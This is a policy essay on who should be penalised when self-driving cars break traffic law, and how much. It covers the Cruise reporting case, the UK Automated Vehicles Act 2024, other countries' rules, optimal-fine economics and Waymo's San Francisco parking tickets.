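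Kaplow and Shavell doubted that self-reporting would help with ordinary traffic offences. An officer at the roadside watches every driver who passes, so the police would need about as many officers even if some drivers confessed. Processing reports of many minor violations would also cost a lot compared with the harm the violations do. Both points are weaker for robotaxis, since software can detect violations and file the reports, and the authority can examine logs instead of posting officers.

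A harder problem is that the company knows which breaches had witnesses. The one in ten chance of discovery is an average, and a car that ran a red light on an empty street at 3 a.m. may have only a 1 per cent chance of getting caught. The expected fine is then $100, so the company reports only the breaches that others would have discovered anyway. Random audits would help. If inspectors pick one trip in ten at random and can recognise any breach in the trip's raw data, every breach has at least a one in ten chance of discovery, even if nobody saw it. The company must hand over the data before it learns which trips were selected, or it could edit the logs.

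Audits can also be wrong, for instance when a sensor misreads the speed. In the model, everyone who committed the act confesses, so everyone whom the authority punishes for failing to report is innocent. A real authority would never see such perfect honesty, but it should still let companies contest an audit's findings.

### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation authorities often waive penalties for people who report their own violations. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

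The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon set up a reporting system open to the whole industry. NASA has run it since 1976, because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who files within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

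The system has collected more than two million reports. Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. After a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Mistakes are very unlikely to have increased 60-fold, so most of these incidents must have gone unreported before the law. The rise in reports doesn't show that accidents fell. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and there is no comparable airline industry without protected reporting to measure against.

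Critics object that such schemes excuse offenders. They are right in the Kaplow and Shavell model, because a charge of zero is below the expected fine, so more people would commit the act. Defenders reply that a penalty does little to prevent an honest slip, especially by a pilot who would die in the crash. This is why the American scheme excludes deliberate breaches. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and in 2009 the US Transportation Department's inspector general criticised a related programme at airlines for being open to abuse.

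The defence does not carry over well to robotaxi companies. Almost every software fault is inadvertent, so the same immunity would cancel most sanctions, and the company's managers, unlike pilots, are not on board when there is a crash. A pilot can also report a near miss that nobody else would know about, whereas robotaxis already keep logs that the authority can demand. It would make more sense to protect the engineers and other employees who report what their company has left out.

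### The Cruise case

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car braked hard, ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

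Cruise later published the findings of two firms it had hired, the engineering consultancy Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the map did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October.

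Regulators and Cruise disagree about what happened at those meetings. The California DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped and Cruise did not mention any further movement. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. A Cruise spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol, which also attended, supported the DMV's account. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video at its briefings, and that connection problems probably disrupted playback at three of them. It also found that staff had decided to let the "video speak for itself". The DMV received the full footage on 13 October.

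The part of the video showing the dragging also failed to play at NHTSA. Cruise sent the agency a complete copy the same day but left the dragging out of its written report, although the form called for "post-crash details". According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also left it out of the ten-day report and first described it in writing on 3 November.

The bad connection cannot explain what Cruise told the CPUC. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) describes a phone call on 3 October in which a Cruise employee told an analyst that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The employee did not mention the dragging. The CPUC got the full video on 19 October, two weeks after asking for footage.

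On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The company halted its driverless cars nationwide and in November recalled all 950 of its vehicles to update their software, as Chapman (2024) reported in the news story *NHTSA*. The chief executive left, and nine other people left in December alone.

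Cruise later faced a CPUC fine of at most $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, and it offered to pay $75,000. According to Local News Matters, Cruise's president raised the offer at a hearing when the judge asked why the company should pay less than the maximum. San Francisco's transport agency objected in its *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024) that the settlement relied on reports Cruise had commissioned, and asked for rules that would give the CPUC complete video of crashes. Claims Journal (2024) reported in June that Cruise would pay the full $112,500.

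In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports. The NHTSA order also required Cruise to report its cars' known traffic violations every 90 days, including those that had not led to a citation. This requirement was the closest in the case to self-reporting of breaches, but Cruise's robotaxi business ended within three months, so there was little time to see how well it worked.

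The criminal case followed in November. Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, run a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year. Prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the agreement within three years. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* lists the company's cooperation among the reasons for the deal, though Cruise began cooperating only after learning that the government was investigating. Kaplow and Shavell would give little credit for such late cooperation, since in their analysis the discount should shrink as the authority gathers its own evidence.

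On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. Cruise never regained its driverless permits.

### What Cruise was punished for

The three fines total $2,112,500, and all were for what Cruise told regulators or left out. No authority fined Cruise for running over the pedestrian or dragging her. Cruise did pay her an $8 million settlement for her injuries, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

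The October suspension cost Cruise far more than the fines, but it is harder to tell how much of it was due to the crash and how much to the company's lack of candour. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Either was a legal ground for suspension. The dragging alone would probably have brought one. In 2021, the DMV withdrew the driverless permit of another company, Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider and a sign, and the California State Assembly mentions no dispute about honesty in that case. After a series of blocked roads and a collision with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV had only persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, but those incidents were less serious than dragging a person under a car. The omissions probably made the suspension harder to lift, because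 Cruise had to convince the DMV that it had fixed the problem and the DMV had reason to doubt its word.

It is even less certain that the suspension ended the business. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and it expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. GM had obvious reasons to prefer that explanation, but robotaxis were already expensive before October 2023. Still, more than a year without driverless service in California must have made it harder for Cruise to catch up.

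Cruise does not seem to have carefully calculated the benefits of hiding the truth. It gave NHTSA the full video within a day, and Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on showing that a human driver had caused the accident. The firm found no proof that staff meant to mislead officials at the briefings, although Cruise later admitted intent in the criminal case, which concerned the written report. The CPUC did not have to decide whether Cruise acted with intent, because its rule against misleading the commission does not require it. That seems sensible for any reporting duty, since outsiders can check what a report omits far more easily than they can find out why it was omitted.

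A company that did calculate would find fines of this size almost irrelevant. Suppose a permit is worth $1 billion to it, and a full report carries a 30 per cent chance of losing the permit. If it hides the facts and the authority finds out, it loses the permit for certain and pays $2.1 million in fines. The company gains by hiding the facts if the chance of discovery is below 29.9 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if there were no fines. To make honesty the better choice, the authority could raise the chance of discovery through audits, or make an honest company much less likely to lose its permit. If a full report carried a 5 per cent chance of losing the permit, the company would gain by hiding the facts only if the chance of discovery was below about 5 per cent.

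## Who should bear the sanction

Cruise wrote the software, owned the cars and ran the taxi service, so the authorities never had to choose between companies. Other services divide these roles among companies, including one that Uber and the driving-software start-up Wayve launched in September 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). If a car in such a service ran a red light with nobody at the wheel, an authority could pursue either company, the carmaker, the car's owner, a remote worker or a passenger.

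Three questions help narrow the list: whether the party could have prevented the breach, whether it can pay, and whether it has the evidence to find the cause and contest a mistaken charge. The emphasis on prevention draws heavily on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

### Six candidates for one red light

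Suppose the software misses a red light because a branch hides half of it.

A passenger in the back of a self-driving car can't stop it from breaking a rule. A person behind the wheel can brake, but only if they are watching, and some systems let them look away. That person can usually pay a $486 fine but not the damages for a death. They also have little evidence of whether the software was driving, because the logs belong to a company that may prefer to blame them.

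A vehicle's owner is the easiest party to find, since they can be traced through the number plate. A private owner can clean the sensors and install updates, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for a breach caused by mud on a camera. However, they cannot rewrite the software. The owner of a fleet may be a leasing firm that has plenty of money but no influence on how the vehicles drive.

Remote assistants help cars that get stuck, so they cannot stop a breach if the car never asks for help. They can cause one, however. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco entered a junction on red after a remote worker wrongly told it to go, and a moped rider fell. Even in that case, the company had chosen the worker's training, screen and workload. An assistant also cannot pay a large penalty, and the company keeps the recording.

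The fleet operator decides where and when the cars run. It can take the junction off its routes within minutes, it can normally pay, and it knows where each car went. But if it bought the software from another firm, it cannot repair the fault and may be unable to find it.

The software developer can correct how every car reads half-hidden signals, and it has the recordings to test the correction. A large developer can pay a penalty, but a start-up may own little besides its code. Individual programmers are a poor target because they may be unable to foresee what a self-learning system will do. Responsibility is also shared, and *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) describes its "diffusion" among the many people who build and use a robot.

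The vehicle maker usually has the most assets, and it controls the brakes and often the position of the cameras. It is the obvious party to sanction if it also wrote the software. Otherwise, it can do no more about the branch than the operator can.

The developer seems the best party to sanction for ordinary driving errors, and the operator for failures in maintenance, routes and remote help. But a photograph of a car running a red light doesn't show which kind of failure caused it. A law can avoid this problem by making one company responsible for every breach and leaving it to recover the cost from the others.

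### Britain's self-driving entity

Britain took this approach in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Before the government authorises a car to drive itself, a company (or, in theory, an individual) must take on the role of "authorised self-driving entity". The entity then has general responsibility for keeping the car's driving safe and legal. It can be the developer or the carmaker, but it must be competent, of good repute and of good financial standing.

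The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that good financial standing means having enough money to update the software throughout the car's life, respond to the regulator and pay any penalties. It suggests a company might prove this with a bank balance, an overdraft or insurance. An overdraft seems weak proof, since a bank can withdraw it just when the company gets into trouble.

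Under the Act, a car "commits a traffic infraction" if it does anything that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. The regulator must assume that nobody can prove anything about this imaginary driver's state of mind. An offence that requires proof of intent therefore doesn't count, but running a red light does, because a driver can commit that offence without meaning to.

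Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take over, known as the user-in-charge. This person commits no offence if the car drives badly while the system is driving. The immunity continues briefly after a handover if even a careful driver could not have avoided the offence, for instance because the car was already halfway across a junction on red. Users-in-charge must be awake, sober and licensed, but the Department for Transport says they may take their eyes off the road and use the car's built-in screen.

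The immunity has four exceptions:

- If the car properly asks the person to take over, they answer for the driving once the time to respond has run out. They stay immune if the offence happens because the car fails to handle an unanswered request safely. UN Regulation 157 sets the minimum time at ten seconds, but the Act gives no figure.
- They answer for where the car has stopped or parked if they choose to walk away from it.
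- They answer for unpaid tolls and congestion charges.
- They answer for the driving if they tamper with the car, or know that somebody else has, so that the system runs where it has no authorisation.

Anyone who claims the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. To do so, they must show that the system was on, and the best proof is in the company's logs. Ministers can require companies to share data. Without such a requirement, an innocent motorist would depend on help from the company that would take the blame if the motorist were cleared.

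If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, and anyone who uses such a car without a licensed operator commits a crime. The operator must detect and respond to problems, and it must pass the same tests of repute, financial standing and competence. One company can hold both roles.

When the self-driving entity and the operator are separate, the entity bears the sanction for a traffic infraction unless the operator's breach of its licence rules was the only cause. Suppose a software fault stops a car across a junction and the operator's remote team takes 20 minutes to respond, although the operator's licence allows five. The entity is sanctioned for the infraction because its software was part of the cause, and the regulator can sanction the operator separately for the slow response.

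### What the British regulator can do

After an infraction, the regulator can use several sanctions against the entity:

- A compliance notice orders it to make similar infractions less likely, for instance by changing how its software reads half-hidden signals.
- A redress notice orders it to make up for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance" to road users. If the notice awards someone money, that person can recover it as a debt.
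- A monetary penalty notice imposes a fine. Ignoring an earlier notice can also bring a fine, which may grow each day until the company complies.
- The regulator can change, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. It can also suspend the authorisation on suspicion alone while it investigates.

Under a schedule to the UK Act, the regulator must send a notice of intent and consider the company's reply before it issues any of the three notices. The Department for Transport wants the regulator to begin with advice and warnings where it can, and then to weigh how serious the incident was, what caused it, whether it had happened before and how well the company had complied in the past. Officials contrast this approach with the strict criminal enforcement that human drivers face.

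Ministers must still set a maximum fine. The officials' models from other industries include caps of 10 per cent of turnover, £2 million, and £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £1 billion, those caps would be £100 million, £2 million and £40 million.

The Act's criminal penalties for companies mainly punish dishonesty about safety. Giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding information it has required, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Ministers can require a company to nominate a person responsible for its information. If the company commits the offence, that person is guilty too unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions.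 Senior managers are also guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

In a case like that of Cruise, whose written reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, British prosecutors could charge the person the company had nominated, without working out which of more than 100 employees was to blame. That person would have to show what they had done to get the report right. This gives at least one person inside the company a strong reason to ask awkward questions, though a company could nominate somebody too junior to get answers.

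None of this applies to cars on British roads yet. Until the first car is authorised, there are no self-driving entities to fine and nobody has the immunity. The government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out a draft that would hold the cars to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

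One part of the Act is already in force. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to the Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Permit holders can carry paying passengers without a driver, but in London they also need the consent of the city's transport authority, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Popa reports that by early September no operator in London had completed even the first stage of an application. Uber and Wayve instead licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, in which a licensed driver sits at the wheel and is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is driving.

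### France and Germany

France has used criminal law more directly. Under an ordinance of April 2021, in effect since September 2022, a driver is not criminally responsible for what the car does while an automated system controls it within its conditions of use. The driver must stay ready to take over, and becomes responsible again after taking over or ignoring a request to do so. While the system is in control, the vehicle maker is criminally responsible for unintentional deaths and injuries if prosecutors establish fault.

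The French rule is simple for victims to understand, and it names a party that can usually pay. But the maker may not have written the software, and the rule on the maker's responsibility covers only death and injury, so it does little when a car runs a red light on an empty street. Fault may also be hard to establish when a learned system fails in a way nobody foresaw. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) examines whether German law might permit such risks because the systems benefit society, which would leave nobody criminally liable. Britain avoids this problem for traffic infractions because the regulator can fine the entity without proving that anyone was at fault.

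German law divides the duties among three parties. A 2021 act requires driverless cars in approved areas to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the car constantly. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must stop safely and can propose a way forward for the supervisor to decide on. The supervisor normally needs a driving licence and a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree.

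The car's keeper must maintain it, ensure that someone acts as supervisor, and store data such as the car's position and the supervisor's interventions. The manufacturer must show that the car is secure against hacking and assess its risks. Each duty falls to a party that can carry it out, and a human handles the exceptions that are hardest to program. This arrangement works less well for the half-hidden traffic light. The car doesn't detect that it is about to break a rule, so it never alerts the supervisor, and the keeper may have maintained it perfectly. The authorities can act against the car's operating permit, but no party has the British entity's general responsibility for each infraction.

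Germany and Britain also have different rules for cars that sometimes need a driver. Under a 2017 amendment to German law, a person who switches on an automated system is still legally the driver. They may turn their attention away but must take over when the system signals them to or when the need is obvious. A German driver charged with running a red light would have to argue that they had behaved properly, whereas a British user-in-charge would only have to prove that the system was on and had not handed over control.

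### American states that redefine the driver

In the United States, each state decides who counts as the driver of a driverless car. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes human drivers and driverless cars as being in "two different legal realities".

In Arizona, the automated driving system counts as the driver when officials assess whether a car has complied with traffic law. Laws addressed to "drivers" therefore apply to an empty car, but software cannot pay a fine. The state therefore also requires a company to acknowledge, before it runs cars with nobody aboard, that it can receive citations for their violations. Police have sometimes found this difficult to use. When a Phoenix officer stopped a Waymo that had driven into an oncoming lane in June 2024, the officer could not cite a computer, according to the police record.

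Since 2017, Texas traffic law has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator, even if the owner is nowhere near the car, so the owner pays for violations. This works well when a company owns its whole fleet. DeGeurin reports that as many as five Waymos in Austin blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting, and there would be little doubt that Waymo was the party to cite.

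The Texas rule becomes unclear once ordinary people buy driverless cars. The buyer owns the car, but the developer may keep ownership of the software and license it to the buyer. If "owner of the system" means the buyer, the fine goes to somebody who can't fix the fault. California avoids the question by sending its notices to the manufacturer, and Britain avoids it by keeping a public register that names the entity responsible for each authorised vehicle.

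### Two cases in which the human answered

Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe in 2018 had several causes inside Uber, including the decision to turn off emergency braking. Prosecutors nevertheless said in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

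The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not punish anyone, concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because of her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, poor oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

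Vasquez clearly passes the test of prevention for that night, since the board thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. She does badly on the other two tests, because she could not have paid compensation for a death and Uber held the data on how its software had behaved. She alone faced charges, perhaps partly because a camera inside the car had recorded where she was looking, while the decisions behind the software were spread among many people over many months. Her conviction could not correct any of those decisions. Uber went back to two people per car and turned on automatic braking before it resumed testing, long before her indictment.

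Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system requires the driver to watch the road at all times. If the car runs a red light, the driver gets the ticket, as if they had been steering. The driver can also be prosecuted for a crash. In 2019 a Tesla running Autopilot, an earlier system, left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people. The driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

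NHTSA, which can order recalls but does not write traffic tickets, treats the same behaviour as a possible defect. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights or driving into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December 2025 the agency had counted 80 violations. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a deeper engineering analysis and then a recall.

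Several of the red-light cases happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla took action to fix the problem there. Tickets to drivers fall short in such cases. Each driver could have braked, but nobody could have learned from a single ticket that the cars shared a fault, and no driver could have corrected it. The investigation reached Tesla, which could, but only after dozens of reports, whereas a ticket can follow a single breach.

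### Does the blame land on the nearest human?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Vasquez is the usual example from driving, but the problem also arises in surgery. In Gless and Whalen-Bridge's edited volume, Janneke de Snaijer finds that Swiss criminal law holds surgeons responsible to an unreasonable degree for what surgical robots do, while also requiring them to use new technology.

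Defenders of driver responsibility reply that supervision is a real safeguard. If drivers knew that the company would always be held responsible for the car, they argue, more of them would look at their phones, and people would die before the software improved. This is a convincing reason to keep some penalty for a supervisor who isn't watching, but it doesn't justify exempting the company.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose a million supervised cars each drive 10,000 kilometres a year. Each driver must step in once every 1,000 kilometres to prevent a breach, and misses one such moment in 50. The fleet then commits 200,000 breaches a year. A ticket that makes one driver perfectly attentive prevents one breach every five years. A software update that halves the number of these moments prevents 100,000 a year. Tickets would have the same effect only if they halved lapses across the fleet,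 and people find it very hard to stay alert when a car almost always drives well.

If the driver answers for a "supervised" system and the company for a driverless one, companies also have an incentive to avoid traffic penalties by keeping a person in the seat and calling that person responsible. The British Act limits this by making it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself. It would be fairer still to hold people responsible only for what they had a realistic chance to prevent. The British handover rules come close to this, since the car must give a warning the person can perceive and enough time to respond before responsibility shifts.

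### Does one responsible company let the suppliers off?

A self-driving entity may buy its cameras, maps and chips from other firms. If a faulty camera makes its cars run red lights, the entity pays the fine, and critics worry that the camera maker has no reason to improve the camera.

The standard reply is that the entity can use contracts to pass the pressure on to its suppliers. Suppose a camera fault costs the entity £1 million a year in penalties, and the camera maker could fix it for £300,000. The entity gains by paying for the fix, demanding it under the contract or switching to another supplier. The regulator does not have to understand the supply chain, and the companies cannot stall a case by blaming each other.

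This reply depends on the entity knowing that the camera is at fault, and it may not know if the supplier keeps its design secret. The reply also works badly when the supplier is the stronger party. A small taxi firm that licenses its software from one of a handful of developers probably cannot make the developer cover its fines. In that case it is better to choose a different entity, and the government could refuse to authorise a firm that cannot change the software it answers for. The Act's competence requirement seems to allow this.

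British regulators would have limited means of investigating a supplier themselves. Their information notices go to the self-driving entity or the operator, though a notice can require the company to produce anyone who has done paid work for it, which could include a contractor's engineer. The Act also creates separate inspectors, who can demand information from anyone, including a supplier, but their job is to find the cause of an incident, not to assign blame. If they traced a series of red-light breaches to a camera, the entity would still pay the fine, but it would know which supplier to confront.

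## How large the penalty should be

Lawmakers who make one company responsible for a red-light breach must still decide how much it should pay. California's $486 fine for human drivers is a poor guide, because it comes with a licence point and was designed for individuals. Economists start instead from the harm a breach causes and the chance that the authority catches it.

### Harm divided by the chance of detection

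As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company that looks only at averages commits a breach if its gain *g* exceeds *pf*, the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. If the breach does expected harm *h* to other people, it does more harm than good when *g* is smaller than *h*. To deter the company in exactly those cases, the authority sets *pf* equal to *h*, which gives:

*f* = *h*/*p*

*Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) traces this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Economists then mostly neglected the subject until Becker (1968) took it up in *Crime and Punishment*. If conviction is certain, Becker's fine equals the harm plus the cost of catching the offender. He adds in a footnote that the fine should exceed the harm if offenders sometimes escape.

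If a red-light breach carries a one in 10,000 chance of a crash that costs $5 million, its expected harm is $500. If the police catch one breach in 50 (*p* = 0.02), the fine should be $25,000. If shared logs raise *p* to 0.9, the fine should be about $556. The company pays $500 per breach on average either way. If each case also costs the authority $100 to process, Polinsky and Shavell would add that $100 to the fine.

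Becker also concluded that the authority should raise the fine as far as it can and catch very few offenders, because detection costs money and a higher fine costs almost nothing. That would be bad advice for robotaxis, because every detected breach also helps engineers find the fault. One fine of $25,000 and 45 fines of $556 cost the company about the same, but the 45 fines come with evidence about 45 breaches instead of one.

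### Where the formula fails

The formula applies only if a company cares solely about average costs. People who dislike risk will pay to avoid a small chance of a large fine, so the best fine for them may be lower. (By the same logic, Becker notes, offenders who respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity must like risk.) Alphabet is large enough to treat a $25,000 fine as an average cost, but a start-up might not be.

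The company must also be able to pay the penalty. A start-up with $3 million cannot pay for a $5 million crash, so a sanction imposed only after a crash will deter it too little. But it can pay $556 each time one of its cars runs a red light. Polinsky and Shavell give this as one reason to penalise dangerous acts instead of the harm that sometimes follows, and it is a good argument for fining breaches that hurt nobody.

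Setting a penalty requires an estimate of the harm, which is hard to make when the harm depends on luck. For example, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to the Austin mass shooting in March 2026. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) describes a police officer talking to the company through the car's speaker for at least a minute before the car left. The ambulance took another route, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the encounter did not significantly hinder the response. A fine based on the outcome would be close to zero, but a fine based on expected harm would be much larger, because the same delay could kill a patient on another night.

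Without random audits, the chance of detection varies from breach to breach, so a fine based on the average chance is too high at busy junctions, where breaches are more likely to be detected, and too low on empty streets.

Mistakes weaken the fine too. Suppose that, among the cases it examines, the authority wrongly clears a share *ε*A of the guilty and wrongly penalises a share *ε*C of the innocent. An honest company now pays some fines and a dishonest one escapes some, so the difference between them shrinks. To restore deterrence, the fine has to rise to:

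*f* = *h* / ( *p*(1 − *ε*A − *ε*C) )

If both error rates are 10 per cent, the $556 fine becomes $694. But a higher fine costs companies fined by mistake more, so it would often be better to spend money on more accurate checks.

Finally, many people make a company's decisions, and a fine on the company may not affect all of them. A firm that pays for all the harm it does has every reason, in theory, to control its staff. But a manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may never see the fines, especially if they come out of another department's budget months later.

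### When it pays to fix a fault

A human driver who pays a fine can take more care at the next light. A company has to decide whether to pay engineers to change the software, and that cost is much the same whether the fault causes ten breaches or ten thousand. If the fault would cause *N* more breaches and the fix costs *C*, the company saves money by fixing it when:

*Npf* > *C*

Suppose the fix costs $2 million and every breach brings a $115 ticket. The fix pays for itself only if it prevents more than 17,000 breaches. If the police catch only one breach in 50, it must prevent about 870,000. If the fine is instead *h*/*p*, the harm per breach divided by the probability of detection, and each breach does $500 of harm, the threshold is 4,000 breaches whatever the detection rate. At that threshold, the harm prevented equals the cost of the fix.

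A fault that makes a fleet of Waymo's size run nine red lights a day would cause 4,000 breaches in about 15 months. At $115 a ticket, the fleet's operator could leave the fault unfixed for more than five years before the tickets cost as much as the fix. A company with 100 cars and the same fault would take about 55 years to reach 4,000 breaches. Such a long delay may be acceptable while the fleet is tiny, but a regulator should count the breaches the company's planned growth will bring.

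The calculation also gives a reason to fine the software's developer. Suppose five operators license the same faulty software, each expects 1,000 breaches at $500 each, and fixing the fault would cost $2 million. No operator would pay that much to avoid $500,000 in fines. A developer liable for all five operators' breaches would fix the fault, because leaving it in place would mean $2.5 million in fines.

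### What the penalty should be charged on

A fine doesn't have to be per breach. Imagine a company whose 1,000 cars drive 50 million miles a year on one software version and bring in $300 million. They commit 3,000 breaches, each doing $500 of harm, so the company should pay $1.5 million. Any of five units could raise that sum:

| Unit | Rate | Saving if the company halves its breaches | How to cut the bill without driving better |
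|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | $500 | $750,000 | Hide breaches |
| Vehicle | $1,500 | None | Run fewer cars for longer hours |
| Mile | 3 cents | None | Drive less |
| Faulty software version | $1.5 million | None, unless the fault disappears | Release updates less often |
| Revenue | 0.5 per cent | None | Book the revenue in another company |

Only the charge per breach rewards a partial improvement. A charge per mile could do the same if the authority reset it every year from an audited breach rate, and it would avoid thousands of separate cases. It would also make the company pay more as its vehicles drive more. This matters because, as Polinsky and Shavell show, a company that pays only when it falls below a standard of care can meet the standard, pay nothing and ignore the harm that its extra miles still cause.

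Each of the 3,000 breaches put different people at risk, and the company could have prevented further breaches at any time by fixing the fault or taking the cars off the road. This weakens the fairness argument for charging per software version, which is that the engineers made only one mistake. A charge per version makes more sense when an audit finds a serious fault before it has caused many breaches, and it should then reflect the harm the fault would probably have done. However, companies might bundle their updates to avoid the charge, which would delay repairs.

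Bentham thought fines should depend on the offender's fortune. Becker disagreed, because the harm from an offence is the same whoever commits it. For companies, Becker's argument seems stronger. A firm that weighs a $500 fine against a $400 precaution should choose the precaution whether it earns $1 million or $1 billion. Revenue is more useful for setting the maximum fine, as in the models British officials are considering. A fixed cap high enough to ruin a start-up might still be less than a large company would save by not fixing a fault.

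### 8,309 parking tickets

*Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo drove around San Francisco in November 2026 with a parking ticket on its windshield. Parking is the only area where an American city has fined a robotaxi company thousands of times, so it is the best available test of small, frequent penalties.

The San Francisco figures come from city data that Gazetteer SF obtained for *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Waymo received 4,178 of the tickets in 2025 and the other 4,131 by mid-July 2026. It received 589 in 2024, when its fleet had about 300 cars, according to heise online's *Waymo*.

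Fleet growth explains part of the increase. Gazetteer SF reported more than 800 cars in the Bay Area fleet in August 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. That works out to about two tickets per car in 2024, five in 2025 and an annual rate of six in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, weekly tickets rose by about 80 per cent and the fleet grew by about 50 per cent, so fleet growth probably accounts for most of the latest rise. The jump from 2024 to 2025 was too large for fleet growth alone to explain. The later fleet counts include cars that work outside the city, so the rates within the city are probably higher.

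Whether six tickets per car is a lot depends on how often the cars stop. San Francisco issued 1.2 million parking tickets in 2024, or about 2.4 for each of its nearly 500,000 registered vehicles, though visitors received some of them. A robotaxi stops at the kerb far more often than a private car, so tickets per stop would be a fairer measure. Neither the city nor the company has published that figure, but miles are a rough substitute. Two versions of Waymo's safety page, with data through March and June 2026, show that its cars drove 15.3 million driverless miles in the Bay Area from April through June. At the year's average rate, they would have received about 1,900 tickets in that time, or one every 8,000 miles.

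The tickets are concentrated in certain violations and places. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports that 2,038 were for stopping in stands reserved for buses and certain other vehicles. One address near Fisherman's Wharf, 85 North Point Street, accounts for 577, about one a day. Waymo told reporters that it pays its tickets "like any other driver", works with the city's programme for fleets and keeps improving its software.

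Several explanations fit these figures. Herger blames the city, because the cars stop where passengers request them and legal kerb space is scarce. Ottenheimer (2026), in *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites*, thinks Waymo is buying cheap parking, at about $1.96 per car per day. A third possibility is that Waymo has not noticed how many tickets come from a few addresses.

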